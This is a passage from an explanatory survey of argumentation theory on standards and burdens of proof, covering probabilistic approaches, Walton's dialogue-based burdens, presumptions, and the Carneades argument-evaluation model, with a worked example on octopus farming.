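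Christian Dahlman disagrees, arguing that on plausible assumptions the count does favour the organisers. It might, because a person who climbs fences is more likely than a paying customer to turn up at a rodeo that is easy to get into. Marcello Di Bello thinks the answer depends on background information the example leaves out. So Cheng's approach can handle both cases, but only by making a disputed assumption in each.

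### Evidence that tracks the truth

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the trouble with the head count is that it isn't sensitive. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the organisers would have counted 500 payments instead of 499 and sued him anyway. A witness who says she saw him climb the fence may be wrong, but she probably wouldn't have said it if he had paid at the gate. Sensitivity can also explain why a DNA match seems better than a head count, since a match would probably not have turned up if the sample had come from somebody else.

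This convincingly explains how the spectator differs from someone whom a witness has identified. But it is less clear why courts should care about the difference if a statistic would lead to fewer mistakes. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher answer that the difference affects people's incentives. If the court will hold every spectator liable because most of them didn't pay, buying a ticket doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. Evidence that depends on what each person did gives people a reason to pay.

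Sensitivity does not help with the conjunction problem. The pedestrian may have one sensitive piece of evidence that the cyclist was careless and another that he caused her injury, and each may still leave a 0.4 chance of error. A court needs another rule for combining the two pieces of evidence. Sensitivity looks more like an extra condition on evidence than a replacement for a standard of proof.

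### Missing statistics and overlapping arguments

Gordon and Walton refuse to treat standards as probabilities for more practical reasons, and Carneades uses weights and thresholds instead. One reason is that the statistics are usually missing. For example, nobody knows how often tenants burn worktops and then deny it, or how often a friend who supports a tenant's story is telling the truth.

A probabilist can reply that a probability need not be a frequency. It can express how confident someone is, and it only needs to be as precise as the situation requires. Probabilists can also test a range of starting points to see whether the result changes, and it often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. Matching hair is 40 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent, and a DNA match is 200 times more likely. Multiplying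 these together gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.89. Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 would give about 0.44, and 1 to 100 would give about 0.99. The presumption of innocence suggests starting low, but it doesn't settle which starting odds a juror should use. With a threshold of 0.91, jurors who agree about all the evidence could reach opposite verdicts.

Gordon and Walton's other reason is that arguments are rarely independent, so people cannot simply multiply their effects. If two security cameras film the same spot from a similar angle and the first records a man who looks like the defendant, the second probably will too, whether or not he is the defendant. A court that treated the two recordings as independent evidence would overestimate the strength of the case against the defendant.

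Probabilists have a good answer to this in principle, which is to use a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of claims and evidence, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built one for the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two baby sons. In their network, how one son died affects the probability that the other was murdered. The evidence at her trial raises the probability of guilt from about 0.08 to 0.70, which is too low for a conviction. Evidence found later, that one son had been ill, reduces it to less than 0.005.

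The network avoids the assumption of independence, but someone has to supply its probabilities. A claim that depends directly on ten others, each either true or false, can require 1,024 of them. Few will come from statistics, so Gordon and Walton's complaint about missing numbers applies even more strongly here. Godden and Zenker's account is also incomplete as a replacement for the argument models, because they treat rebuttal as outside the scope of their paper and leave the distinction between linked and convergent reasons to future work.

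### The probability of a moral claim

Better evidence could show whether the tenant burned the worktop. A 0.6 probability that governments should ban octopus farming is harder to interpret. No statistics exist on how often such bans have turned out to be morally right. The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained partial belief through the odds at which a person would accept a bet, but nobody could settle a bet on whether a ban is right.

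Godden and Zenker suggest that a probability can measure how open a commitment is to retraction. A person who gives a claim a probability of 1 would never retract it, and someone who gives it a probability close to 1 cannot foresee circumstances in which she would. An evaluator who puts the case for a ban at 0.6 would mean that she leans towards a ban but can easily imagine changing her mind. Even someone who doubts that moral claims are true or false could use the number this way.

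Such commitments may not have to follow the laws of probability, though. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If a reader has seen one weak argument for a ban, and so gives a probability of 0.2 to the view that there should be a ban, she must give 0.8 to the view that there should not, even if she has seen no argument for that view. Cohen raised this objection about legal evidence. Probabilists answer that a weak argument has a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning that the evidence is almost as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This answer is harder to apply here, because the reader would have to say how probable it is that octopuses suffer if a ban is right, and how probable it is if a ban is wrong.

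She could instead assign probabilities only to the factual premises. Suppose she thinks it four times as bad to ignore real suffering as to protect animals that feel nothing. By Kaplan's rule, she should act as though octopuses can suffer once the probability that they can exceeds 0.2. Her moral judgment is then about how bad each mistake would be, and the probability concerns only what octopuses are like.

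If evaluators do assign a probability to the moral conclusion itself, Kaplan's rule can explain why the two evaluators of the octopus argument wanted different margins. Both might put the probability that the ban is right at 0.6, but the first thinks a mistaken ban and a mistaken refusal to ban are equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5, while the second thinks a mistaken ban is three times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.75. However, how bad each mistake would be is itself a moral question. An evaluator who cares strongly about farmers' livelihoods may therefore give the ban a lower probability, and may also raise his threshold because a mistaken ban would ruin farmers. His concern for livelihoods would then count against the ban twice.

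## How does Walton decide who has to prove what?

In court, the law settles which side loses if a case falls short of the standard of proof. Douglas Walton worked for three decades on where the burden of proof falls in everyday arguments, where no such law applies.

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defined the burden of proof as an allocation in a reasoned dialogue that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. For him, a dialogue has two sides who take turns, a goal, rules for their moves, and a running record of each side's commitments. The definition combines the burden with the standard of proof, as does his later work with Gordon.

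One of Walton's examples is a customer who says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's and wants compensation for its loss. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner. Walton thinks the judge is right to reason from a lack of proof, because it was up to the customer to prove that she handed the dress in. If she argued that she must have handed it in because the cleaner can't prove otherwise, she would also be reasoning from a lack of proof, but that would be a fallacy because it wasn't up to the cleaner to prove anything.

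### The type of discussion

Walton thinks who has the burden of proof depends largely on what people are trying to do. In 1995, he and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue: persuasion, inquiry, deliberation, negotiation, information-seeking and the quarrel. Each type has its own starting situation and shared goal, and its participants also have their own aims.

A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions, and each side tries to win the other over with premises the other accepts. The two sides have equal burdens if they defend opposite theses, but if one side only doubts the other's thesis, the whole burden falls on the side defending it. An inquiry starts from a shared need for proof, and Walton and his co-authors think it normally requires a high standard. In a deliberation, people have to decide what to do, and at the start nobody has a thesis to defend. Negotiation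 doesn't seem to involve an overall burden of proof either, since the parties want a deal.

The type of dialogue isn't always obvious. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, discuss a case from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. An owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a critic advises against it. The investor will pay only if he learns that the property would be profitable, so the owner fails unless he persuades the investor, while the critic can win without saying anything. Silence is still risky for the critic, who can't tell how weak an argument would satisfy the investor. Walton and Macagno think the discussion begins as a deliberation about what to do with the money and turns into a persuasion dialogue about whether the property is profitable, but they acknowledge that other theorists would classify it differently.

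Besides the theses and the rules of the discussion, Walton lists the initial plausibility of each thesis and safety as influences on the burden. Safety can raise the standard, as it did with the little dog, and it can also determine where the burden falls. For example, if Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, he should treat it as loaded until he has checked, even though he has no evidence that it is.

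### One burden for the whole discussion, and others for single moves

Walton calls a burden global if it applies to the whole discussion. A global burden specifies the participants, the thesis that someone must prove or cast doubt on, and the standard of proof. It also determines who has won at the end. The burden of persuasion in a trial works the same way.

A local burden arises when somebody makes a particular move in an argument. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks", and the government replies that it is doing its best to retrain employees humanely. The member's question asserts that the cutbacks are savage and unacceptable, so he has taken on a local burden to show that they are. The government could have asked him to do so, but its reply made it look guilty. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop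 who wrote on rhetoric, compared this kind of mistake to an army marching out of a fort it could easily have held.

Walton and Macagno doubt that everyday talk needs the further distinction lawyers draw between a burden of production and a tactical burden, because most conversations have no judge who could throw out an issue before a jury considers it.

The rules of a discussion can make a surprising difference to the global burden. On a Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after two speakers argued, and the speaker who gained more support won. Walton turned this into a general rule. If the plausibility of the proponent's thesis goes from x to y and that of the respondent's thesis goes from u to z, the proponent wins when

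(y − x) > (z − u)

A thesis that gains no plausibility, or loses some, scores zero. Equal gains make a tie, but if neither thesis gains anything, neither side has met its burden. A proponent who raises her thesis from 0.2 to 0.4 beats a respondent who raises his from 0.7 to 0.8, even though the audience still finds his thesis twice as plausible as hers. These numbers measure plausibility rather than probability, so they need not add up to 1. If the thesis that was more plausible at the end won instead, the respondent would win with the same arguments.

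Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, object that the opening stage, where participants are supposed to fix the global burden, is a fiction. People who disagree just start giving reasons and discover, one reason at a time, what the other person will accept. Each newly disputed claim starts its own small discussion, so one could say that every burden is local. Walton and Macagno answer a similar objection by pointing out that we can't tell whether a remark is relevant without knowing the issue, and the issue belongs to the discussion as a whole.

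This is a good reason to keep a global issue, but it doesn't show that the participants share a global standard. The language model's argument about octopus farming has a clear thesis, but nobody agreed beforehand on how strong the case for it must be.

### Suggesting a restaurant

Walton's claim about deliberation has attracted more criticism. In 2009 he proposed as a working hypothesis that the burden of proof matters in a deliberation only when the deliberation turns into a persuasion dialogue. He and his co-authors later stated flatly that deliberation has no burden of proof.

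Godden and Wells accept a mild version of this. If several colleagues at a conference need to choose somewhere to eat, nobody has to prove anything at the start, because nobody has yet taken a position. But soon one of them will propose a restaurant as a possibility, and later somebody may recommend one, meaning that he thinks the group should go there. Walton agrees that a recommendation needs defending, but he thinks a proposal does not, because the person who makes it hasn't committed herself to anything. In later work, he and his co-authors held that people need not withdraw even a proposal they can't defend.

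Godden and Wells reply that if a move really had no burden of proof, nobody would be allowed to ask for a justification of it. Yet we do this all the time when somebody suggests something outlandish. A colleague who proposes a restaurant that closed last year can't avoid justifying the proposal by saying it was only a suggestion. Godden and Wells conclude that a recommender has to show that the group should do something, while a proposer only has to show, if challenged, that the group could do it. They distinguish four kinds of possibility: worldly, deontic (whether the action is permissible), instrumental and practical.

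In an influential model of deliberation by Peter McBurney, David Hitchcock and Simon Parsons, people who propose an option have a burden of proof but people who recommend one do not, which is almost the reverse of Walton's view. Participants may ask each other for justifications while they are considering proposals, but once somebody recommends an option, they can only vote on it.

Godden and Wells seem to be right that a proposer has a burden, though the burden they describe is light. One could defend Walton on the ground that people have better ideas if they don't have to justify each one immediately. But that is a reason to postpone challenges until people have proposed their ideas, and a proposer who has to answer later still has a burden.

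### What a critical question does

Walton represents the argument from expert opinion as a scheme, or common pattern of defeasible argument: a source is an expert in a field and asserts a claim in that field, so the claim is plausibly true. He attaches six critical questions to the scheme. How credible is the source as an expert? Is the source an expert in the right field? What did the source assert that implies the claim? Is the source personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does the source have evidence for the assertion?

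Walton and Macagno extend Wigmore's example with an argument of this type. The owner says that an expert town planner expects property values in the area to rise. The critic objects that the planner is biased, because he is the owner's brother-in-law. The owner admits this but replies that many other experts agree with him.

Walton's original view was that an appropriate critical question shifts the burden back to the arguer, even if the critic offers nothing to support it. The critic would only have to ask whether the planner is trustworthy, and the argument would lose its force until the owner answered. This rule is attractive when the owner chose the expert and the critic knows nothing about him. But it makes criticism very easy, because a critic with no reason to doubt the planner could ask all six questions and then ask more about each answer.

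The other theory is that a question has no effect until the critic backs it with evidence, such as the family connection here. This rules out idle suspicion, but it gives a careless arguer too much advantage. If the owner had cited "an expert" without giving a name, the critic could hardly produce evidence about the expert's qualifications.

Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, report a compromise that Walton had worked out with Chris Reed and Henry Prakken, in which each theory is right about some questions. If a question asks about something the argument takes for granted, the critic needs no evidence to ask it. If it makes an allegation against the argument, the critic has to support the allegation. Whether the planner knows anything about property values would seem to be a question of the first kind, and whether he is dishonest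 a question of the second. (Carneades encodes this difference by treating some questions as premises and others as exceptions.)

The compromise is sensible, but some questions are hard to classify. "Do other experts agree?" could be a request for the argument's owner to show that they do, or a hint that they don't. If nobody has checked, the argument fails on the first reading and stands on the second. So two people who accept the compromise can still disagree about whether an unanswered question defeats an argument.

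Once the owner has answered, Walton and Godden think he doesn't also have to show that his answer is satisfactory. The critic has to show that it isn't, for instance by finding a planner who expects prices to fall. This prevents endless questioning, because the critic eventually has to bring in evidence of his own. This rule also depends heavily on a competent critic. If the critic knows nothing about town planning, a fluent but false answer will restore the owner's argument just as well as a true one.

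An argument can hold up under all six questions and still lose to a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion, so the questions are not a complete test either. A critic doesn't have to ask them all, since it may be more effective to give that stronger argument straight away. Walton and Godden conclude that the evaluation of a defeasible argument stays open until the discussion ends, when someone weighs the evidence on both sides.

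### Claims that stand until somebody objects

An unchallenged argument from expert opinion creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. Whately made presumptions a standard topic in the study of argument. He held that a claim with a presumption in its favour stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it, whether or not it is probably true. For example, he thought existing institutions had a presumption in their favour, so anyone who wanted to change them had to make the case.

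One presumption can rebut another. In Whately's example, a reformer wants to abolish a restriction, and his opponents say the burden is on those who want change. He answers that every restriction is an evil in itself, so the burden is on those who want to keep the restriction. Whately relied on common sense to decide which side has the stronger presumption, but this helps little if each side thinks common sense favours its own.

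Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define presumption as the status of a claim when anyone who would reject it has the burden of proof. The presumption shifts a local burden, not the burden for the whole discussion. Evidence, a moral consideration or a need for orderly procedure may justify the presumption, and the justification affects how much it takes to overturn the claim. An objector should not normally have to prove the opposite conclusively.

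A presumption is the conclusion of an inference from a fact and a rule. Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, give a Dutch example in which a man demanding compensation for damage to his bicycle has to prove that it was his. He shows that he possesses it. Under Dutch law, a court can presume that someone who possesses a thing owns it, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Without this rule, possession might not have been enough to prove ownership. Macagno and Walton think a presumption is useful when there is some but not enough evidence for a claim, and none against it.

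Outside the law, it is less clear who makes the rules. Alfred Sidgwick complained in 1884 that everyday argument has no authority that could impose presumptions on everyone. He thought that telling someone they have the burden of proof amounts to asking them for a favour, and that the only penalty for refusing is that the audience may remain unconvinced. Godden and Walton don't think this makes presumptions useless in ordinary conversation, but they accept that theorists need to explain which rules bind people there and why.

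In *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, Bodlović (2020) doubts that all presumptions serve the same function. He distinguishes practical presumptions, such as that a defendant is innocent, from cognitive ones, such as that the earth is round. Practical presumptions protect people from serious harm when the facts are uncertain, while cognitive ones identify the claim with the best support for being true. He thinks only practical presumptions give the opponent a burden of proof in the strict sense, meaning a burden to argue. Someone who rejects a cognitive presumption has only a more general burden of reasoning.

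Bodlović has also argued that Walton's presumptions do not shift the burden in any distinctive way, whatever the type of dialogue. Walton typically justifies a presumption by combining some evidence with a practical reason, such as the need to move a stalled discussion forward. But a persuasion dialogue aims to find out whether a claim is true, and the need to move on has no bearing on that. That leaves only the evidence, which falls short of the standard and so doesn't shift the burden. In a deliberation the practical reason does count, but then the presumption is simply the conclusion of a practical argument, and it shifts the burden as any good argument does.

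Walton could reply that the practical reason supports the rule rather than the claim. The convenience of not having to keep every receipt is not evidence that this man owns this bicycle, but it is a good reason for courts to have a rule about possession, and the rule then determines who must produce evidence. This seems to answer the first half of the objection, but it creates a problem for Walton. He wanted to keep presumptions separate from the original allocation of the burden, and held that they operate only once the arguing has begun. A rule that the parties accept before they start arguing looks like part of that original allocation.

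In another of Walton's examples, a pilot lets the passengers unfasten their seat belts after some turbulence has passed, then asks them to refasten them in case there is more, although he has no evidence that there will be. Walton calls this a presumption, but it doesn't meet the condition that there be some evidence for the claim. Bodlović also asks what evidence could overturn it, given that the pilot already has all the available information and none of it points to turbulence. It may be better to say that the pilot is taking an easy precaution than that he is presuming anything about the weather.

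### Should both sides have the same burden?

Some theorists think nobody should have this kind of advantage. Bodlović quotes Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser, of the pragma-dialectics school, who wrote in 2002 that when two parties defend contradictory standpoints, each has a burden of proof for its own. They allow that one party may have to go first, normally the one making the positive claim, but this affects only the order of the arguments. Walton agrees that burdens are equal in a dispute. The standard account of presumption makes an exception when one of the standpoints is a presumption.

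There are many proposals for when to make exceptions. Bodlović lists principles that place the burden on whoever speaks first, makes a controversial claim, makes a positive claim or has better access to the evidence. In one example, David and Luke disagree about who bought the last round of drinks, and Luke has the receipt in his pocket. They will settle the matter fastest if Luke has to produce it. Another principle places the burden on whoever is less biased. If David wants to buy a used car from Luke, Luke knows more about its condition but has a motive to lie, so it may be better for David to find out for himself. This principle can therefore conflict with the one about access to evidence, which would place the burden on Luke.

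Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that legitimate unequal burdens are much less common than people suppose. When the only aim is to discover the truth, they expect the burdens to be equal. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, think this is correct about one kind of burden and wrong about another. They distinguish an attitudinal burden, which is a requirement to have enough evidence for what you believe, from a dialectical burden, which is a requirement to give that evidence to others.

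If you remark that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody should normally ask you for evidence, but someone who denies it owes an explanation. Your dialectical burdens are unequal because arguing for what everyone already accepts would waste time. You both still need evidence for your beliefs, though yours is easy to find.

Attitudinal burdens become unequal when people have to act. Someone about to walk onto a building site needs more evidence that it is safe than someone who stays away needs that it is dangerous, which fits Kaplan's rule about the harm mistakes cause. But attitudinal burdens never shift from one person to another. You still need evidence for a belief after you have found enough, and nothing I say can pass that requirement from you to me.

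Aijaz and colleagues think Dare and Kingsbury almost certainly had attitudinal burdens in mind. If so, much of the disagreement is verbal. The distinction also matters when evaluating a written argument. An evaluator who finds an unsupported premise might fault the writer for not giving evidence, or might accept the premise because she knows that good evidence exists. Two evaluators who agree on the standard of proof can therefore reach different conclusions if they disagree about whether the writer has to supply the evidence.

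Van Eemeren and Houtlosser also require each party to defend its standpoint in the discussion itself, so you would have to give evidence that the dinosaurs went extinct if someone challenged you. This seems reasonable if the challenger is willing to listen, but less so if he will go on to challenge every premise of your answer. Presumptions are useful partly because they let people stop defending their premises at some point.

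### Where people put the burden

In *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), the psychologists Jeremy Bailenson and Lance Rips studied where people place the burden when nobody gives them a rule. They treated a speaker's burden as how much more the speaker has to do to prove that he or she is correct. People who read realistic arguments between two speakers tended to give the greater burden to whoever started the argument.

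The first speakers may simply have made weaker claims. To test this, Bailenson and Rips (1997), in the follow-up *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, wrote two versions of each of nine arguments. In one version of one argument, Ted says that abortion should be legal, Ron says that it should not, and they take turns until each has made three statements. The other version has the same six statements, but Ron begins. Forty-eight people each read one version of every argument and chose the speaker who had "got more to do" to prove himself correct. They chose the first speaker in 58 per cent of the arguments, a small but statistically reliable difference from an even split.

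A separate group of 23 people rated how convincing each statement was on its own, without seeing the arguments. On a scale of one to seven, the first speakers' statements averaged 3.96 and the second speakers' averaged 3.80, which was not a reliable difference. So less convincing statements do not explain why the first speakers had a greater burden.

Opening statements also seemed weaker when people read them as part of an argument. They scored 3.09 on their own, 2.67 in a debate and 2.50 when the same speaker went on to support them unopposed. It is odd that a claim seems weaker when supporting reasons follow it. Bailenson and Rips suggest that the later discussion raises doubts people would not otherwise have had about the opening claim.

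They attribute the effect of speaking first to the speakers' roles. Whoever starts an argument sets its subject and direction, so readers may expect more from that person. This fits the old maxim that whoever asserts something must prove it. But both speakers in these arguments assert something, and on the equal-burden view neither should have the greater burden.

Another possible explanation is that readers were responding to who spoke last. The speakers took turns and made three statements each, so the second speaker always had the last word. When Ted begins, the argument ends with Ron's claim that abortion is murder, and Ted hasn't replied. A reader who says that Ted has more to do may be noticing this unanswered objection. That reader would be judging Ted's tactical burden, not who should lose if the issue remains undecided. Adding a seventh statement, so that the first speaker also spoke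 last, would help to separate the two explanations.

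## How does Carneades compute whether a claim has enough support?

Bailenson and Rips asked people which of two speakers still had more to prove. Gordon and Walton's computer program, Carneades, can be used to answer a related question. A user enters the arguments each side has put forward so far, and the program computes whether a claim would meet its standard of proof if the discussion ended now. The user has to find the arguments in a text and judge how strong they are, because the program does neither.

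*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) sets out the mathematical model behind the program. Gordon and Walton's 2009 revision added numbers to the model, along with versions of the legal standards of proof.

### A graph of statements and arguments

The model represents a debate as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a statement or an argument. Each argument is for or against a single conclusion, and lines connect it to that conclusion and to its premises. Linked premises belong to the same argument, whereas convergent reasons are separate arguments for the same conclusion. A statement and its negation share one point, because any argument for one is an argument against the other.

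Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with an example they admit is contrived, a dispute about whether two people have a contract. The argument for a contract is that the two people made an agreement, and agreements are contracts unless one of the parties is a minor. The argument against is that the agreement was to sell real estate and was not in writing. Further arguments support these premises. A deed is evidence that there was an agreement and that it concerned real estate, and the parties agreed by email, which is a reason to think that the agreement was not in writing.

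The graph contains only arguments that somebody has put forward, so a decisive objection to the contract has no effect on the result if neither party thinks of it. In most logics for defeasible reasoning, by contrast, a conclusion follows from a set of statements whether or not anyone has noticed.

### Three kinds of premise

Suppose someone who wants to enforce a contract says that he made an offer and the other side accepted it, and the other side doesn't reply. Gordon and colleagues explain that under Dutch civil law, he must still support both claims with evidence. If he then produces witnesses and the other side remains silent, the court has to accept his claims. The effect of silence therefore depends on the kind of premise that goes unanswered.

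Carneades has three kinds of premises. Whoever puts forward an argument must support its ordinary premises from the start, but its assumptions only once somebody questions them. An exception makes the argument unusable, but the opponent has to show that it applies.

The result also depends on how far the discussion has got. A statement begins as "stated", becomes "questioned" when somebody disputes it, and ends as "accepted" or "rejected" once someone decides about it. In the table, "acceptable" means the statement meets its own standard of proof.

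| Status of the statement | As an ordinary premise | As an assumption | As an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Holds if acceptable | Holds | Blocks the argument if acceptable |
| Questioned | Holds if acceptable | Holds if acceptable | Blocks the argument if acceptable |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Blocks the argument |
| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Does not block the argument |

Ordinary premises and assumptions differ only in the first row, but that difference can change the result. In the contract example, the claim that a deed exists is an ordinary premise of the argument that there was an agreement, but an assumption of the argument that the agreement was for real estate. If somebody states this claim and nobody supports or questions it, only the second argument works.

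These kinds of premise put Walton's compromise about critical questions into practice. In Gordon and colleagues' version of the argument from expert opinion, the ordinary premises are that the source is an expert in the field and that she asserts the claim. Her credibility as an expert and her having evidence are assumptions, so a critic can challenge either by asking about it. The exceptions are that she is unreliable and that other experts disagree, and the critic has to support these.

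The question "Do other experts agree?" could be either a request or a hint. Gordon and colleagues make it an exception because it is easier to find an expert who disagrees than to prove that none does. But they call such choices a matter of policy that depends on the subject. Making agreement among experts an assumption instead would change the result whenever a critic asked the question and nobody answered.

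### Checking a claim from the bottom up

An argument is applicable if all its premises hold and no exception blocks it. (The 2007 article calls such an argument "defensible".) To determine whether a claim is acceptable, the program must determine which arguments for and against it are applicable. Some of their premises may be acceptable only because of other arguments, so the program applies the same test to the premises, then to the premises of the arguments for those premises, and so on until it reaches statements that need no argument or have none.

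This procedure would never finish if a claim could depend on itself, so the 2007 model doesn't allow circular graphs. With this restriction, Gordon and colleagues prove that every statement is either acceptable or not acceptable. A later version can also handle circular graphs.

Suppose the court in the contract dispute has accepted that there is a deed and that the parties agreed by email. The deed supports the claim that there was an agreement, and nobody has shown that either party is a minor, so the argument for a contract is applicable. The deed also supports the claim that the agreement was for real estate, while the email supports the claim that it was not in writing, so the argument against is applicable as well. Whether there is enough support for a contract now depends on the standard of proof. The 2007 model has three:

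- Scintilla of evidence requires at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- Best argument requires an applicable argument for the claim that ranks above every applicable argument against it.
- Dialectical validity requires at least one applicable argument for the claim and none against it.

The claim that there is a contract meets the first standard, scintilla of evidence. It meets the second only if the user ranks the argument for a contract above the argument against, and it fails the third. The claim that there is no contract also meets the scintilla standard, so under that standard the court could justify a decision either way. Gordon and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the other two standards.

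Gordon (2007), in *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs*, explains the model with a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are doves, but he was also a Republican, and Republicans are hawks. In the example, nobody has yet supported the claim about Republicans, which is an ordinary premise. The argument that Nixon was no dove is therefore not applicable, and the claim that he was a dove meets the best-argument standard. If somebody supported that premise, the user would have to rank the two arguments. Without a ranking, neither "Nixon was a dove" nor "Nixon was not a dove" would be acceptable.

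The ranking has to come from outside the model. Gordon imagines jurors trying out different rankings on a screen to see how each affects the verdict. He notes that nobody had yet formally modelled preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that any of their three standards captured a legal one.

They did use the standards to separate two legal burdens. Every statement starts with a low standard, and the kinds of premise determine who has the burden of production. Once that side has produced something, a higher standard can represent the burden of persuasion. (Self-defence is harder to fit into this scheme, as Prakken and Giovanni Sartor later argued.)

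### Audiences and weights

The 2009 version replaces the ranking with an audience, which has a consistent set of statements it takes for granted and a weight from 0 to 1 for each argument.

A premise holds if the audience takes it for granted, or if the audience has no view on it and the arguments in the graph make it acceptable. If the audience takes the opposite for granted, arguments for the premise make no difference.

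An argument's weight measures how strongly it supports its conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is. An argument with weight 0 gives its conclusion no support, but the conclusion may still be true. A weight of 0.5 means the argument is moderately strong, not that the conclusion has an even chance of being true. The weights of the arguments for and against a claim need not add up to 1.

In the definitions below, *pro* is the weight of the strongest applicable argument for the claim and *con* is the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none. The Greek letters α, β and γ are thresholds.

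Suppose an evaluator assumes all three premises of the language model's argument for banning octopus farming and knows of no farming method that avoids the distress. She gives the argument a weight of 0.75. She also accepts that a ban would take away livelihoods and limit freedom, and gives this argument against the ban a weight of 0.35. The thresholds are α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.3.

| Standard | What the claim needs | The case for a ban |
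|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for it | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | *pro* > *con* | Met: 0.75 > 0.35 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, *pro* > α and *pro* − *con* > β | Met: 0.75 > 0.6 and 0.40 > 0.3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and *con* < γ | Not met: 0.35 is not below 0.3 |
| Dialectical validity | An applicable argument for it and none against | Not met: the argument against is applicable |

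The threshold α prevents a weak argument from meeting the clear and convincing standard just because the opposing argument is even weaker. The threshold β sets the margin by which the supporting argument must outweigh the opposing one. If their weights were 0.4 and 0.05, for instance, the margin of 0.35 would be large enough, but the supporting weight of 0.4 would be too low. The threshold γ limits the weight of the opposing argument, so a strong case for a claim cannot make up for a serious case against it. Even if the evaluator raised the weight of the argument for a ban to 1, the case would still not be beyond reasonable doubt.

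In 2015, Walton and Gordon worded two of these definitions differently, leaving out α and comparing γ with the *weakest* argument against the claim rather than the strongest. The second change looks like a mistake, because an opponent with a serious objection could then help the other side by adding a weak one, which would be compared with γ instead.

### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose somebody develops a farming method that avoids the distress, and the evaluator accepts that it works. The exception now applies, so the argument for a ban is no longer applicable and its weight of 0.75 has no effect. With no other argument for a ban, the case fails even the scintilla standard.

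The same happens if the evaluator rejects the moral rule about severe suffering, since the three premises are linked. If she has no view on the rule, the language model can argue for it. If that argument meets the standard for the premise, the original argument becomes applicable again with its full weight.

In both cases the argument against a ban remains applicable. The claim that governments should *not* ban octopus farming now has one applicable argument for it and none against, so it meets dialectical validity even though that argument's weight is only 0.35. It doesn't meet the clear and convincing standard, because 0.35 is below α. Dialectical validity therefore isn't simply the strictest standard in the 2009 model. A claim with only a weak argument for it can meet dialectical validity if nobody has replied, but even a trivial objection can make a very strongly supported claim fail.

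### Comparing the strongest arguments

The program compares the strongest argument on each side because arguments often overlap. Suppose a critic of the ban says that it would put farmers out of work, then that it would eliminate rural jobs, and then that families on the coast would lose their income. If each version had a weight of 0.35 and the program added the weights, the case against the ban would reach 1.05 and outweigh the case for it, even though the critic had given much the same reason three times. With only the strongest arguments compared, the case against stays at 0.35 however often the critic repeats himself.

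Walton and Gordon say that standards that compare sums of weights would be easy to add, but users would then have to make sure the arguments were independent. Users can also combine several arguments by hand and give the combination a single weight.

### Doubts that disappear

Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Considering Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, support modelling informal logic on a computer, but they think Carneades makes evaluation too simple. One of their objections is that a statement can only be in, out or undecided in the version they discuss, which leaves no way to represent a premise that a reader finds plausible but not certain. If she counts the premise as in, her doubt has no effect and the program overestimates the argument. If she counts it as undecided, it can block the argument completely, and the program then underestimates it.

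The problem gets worse when an argument has several doubtful premises. Each of the three premises about octopus farming had a 0.8 chance of being true, but the chance that all three were true was only about 0.51. An evaluator who finds each premise likely enough to accept will still give the argument its full weight of 0.75, and the case for a ban will meet the clear and convincing standard.

Selinger and Koszowy want premises to have degrees of acceptability, and an argument to lose weight when its premises are doubtful. One simple rule is to multiply the argument's weight by the acceptability of each premise. If each premise has an acceptability of 0.8, the weight of the argument for a ban falls from 0.75 to about 0.38. That still narrowly outweighs the argument against, at 0.35, but no longer meets the clear and convincing standard. If each premise is at 0.75, the weight falls to about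 0.32, which fails even the preponderance standard.

Carneades allows the evaluator to take her doubts into account when she chooses the weight, but this makes the weight harder to interpret. Someone who sees a weight of 0.38 can't tell whether she doubts that octopuses suffer or thinks that their suffering is a weak reason for a ban. If new research removes her doubts about suffering, she also has to remember to change the weight herself.

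Selinger and Koszowy acknowledge that degrees also cause a problem when premises overlap. Suppose the language model had listed "octopuses can suffer" and "octopuses can have painful experiences" as separate premises. These claims are nearly the same, so a rule that treats them as independent would lower the weight twice for one doubt. Carneades avoids this mistake because an extra premise that the evaluator accepts makes no difference.

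Doubts about the opposing argument's premises can disappear as well. Suppose the argument against a ban depends on the premise that companies would open octopus farms if the law allowed it, and the evaluator finds the arguments for and against this premise equally strong. The premise then fails the preponderance standard, so the argument against a ban is not applicable, and the case for a ban meets all five standards. An evaluator who is undecided about whether companies would open farms gets the same result as one who is sure they wouldn't.

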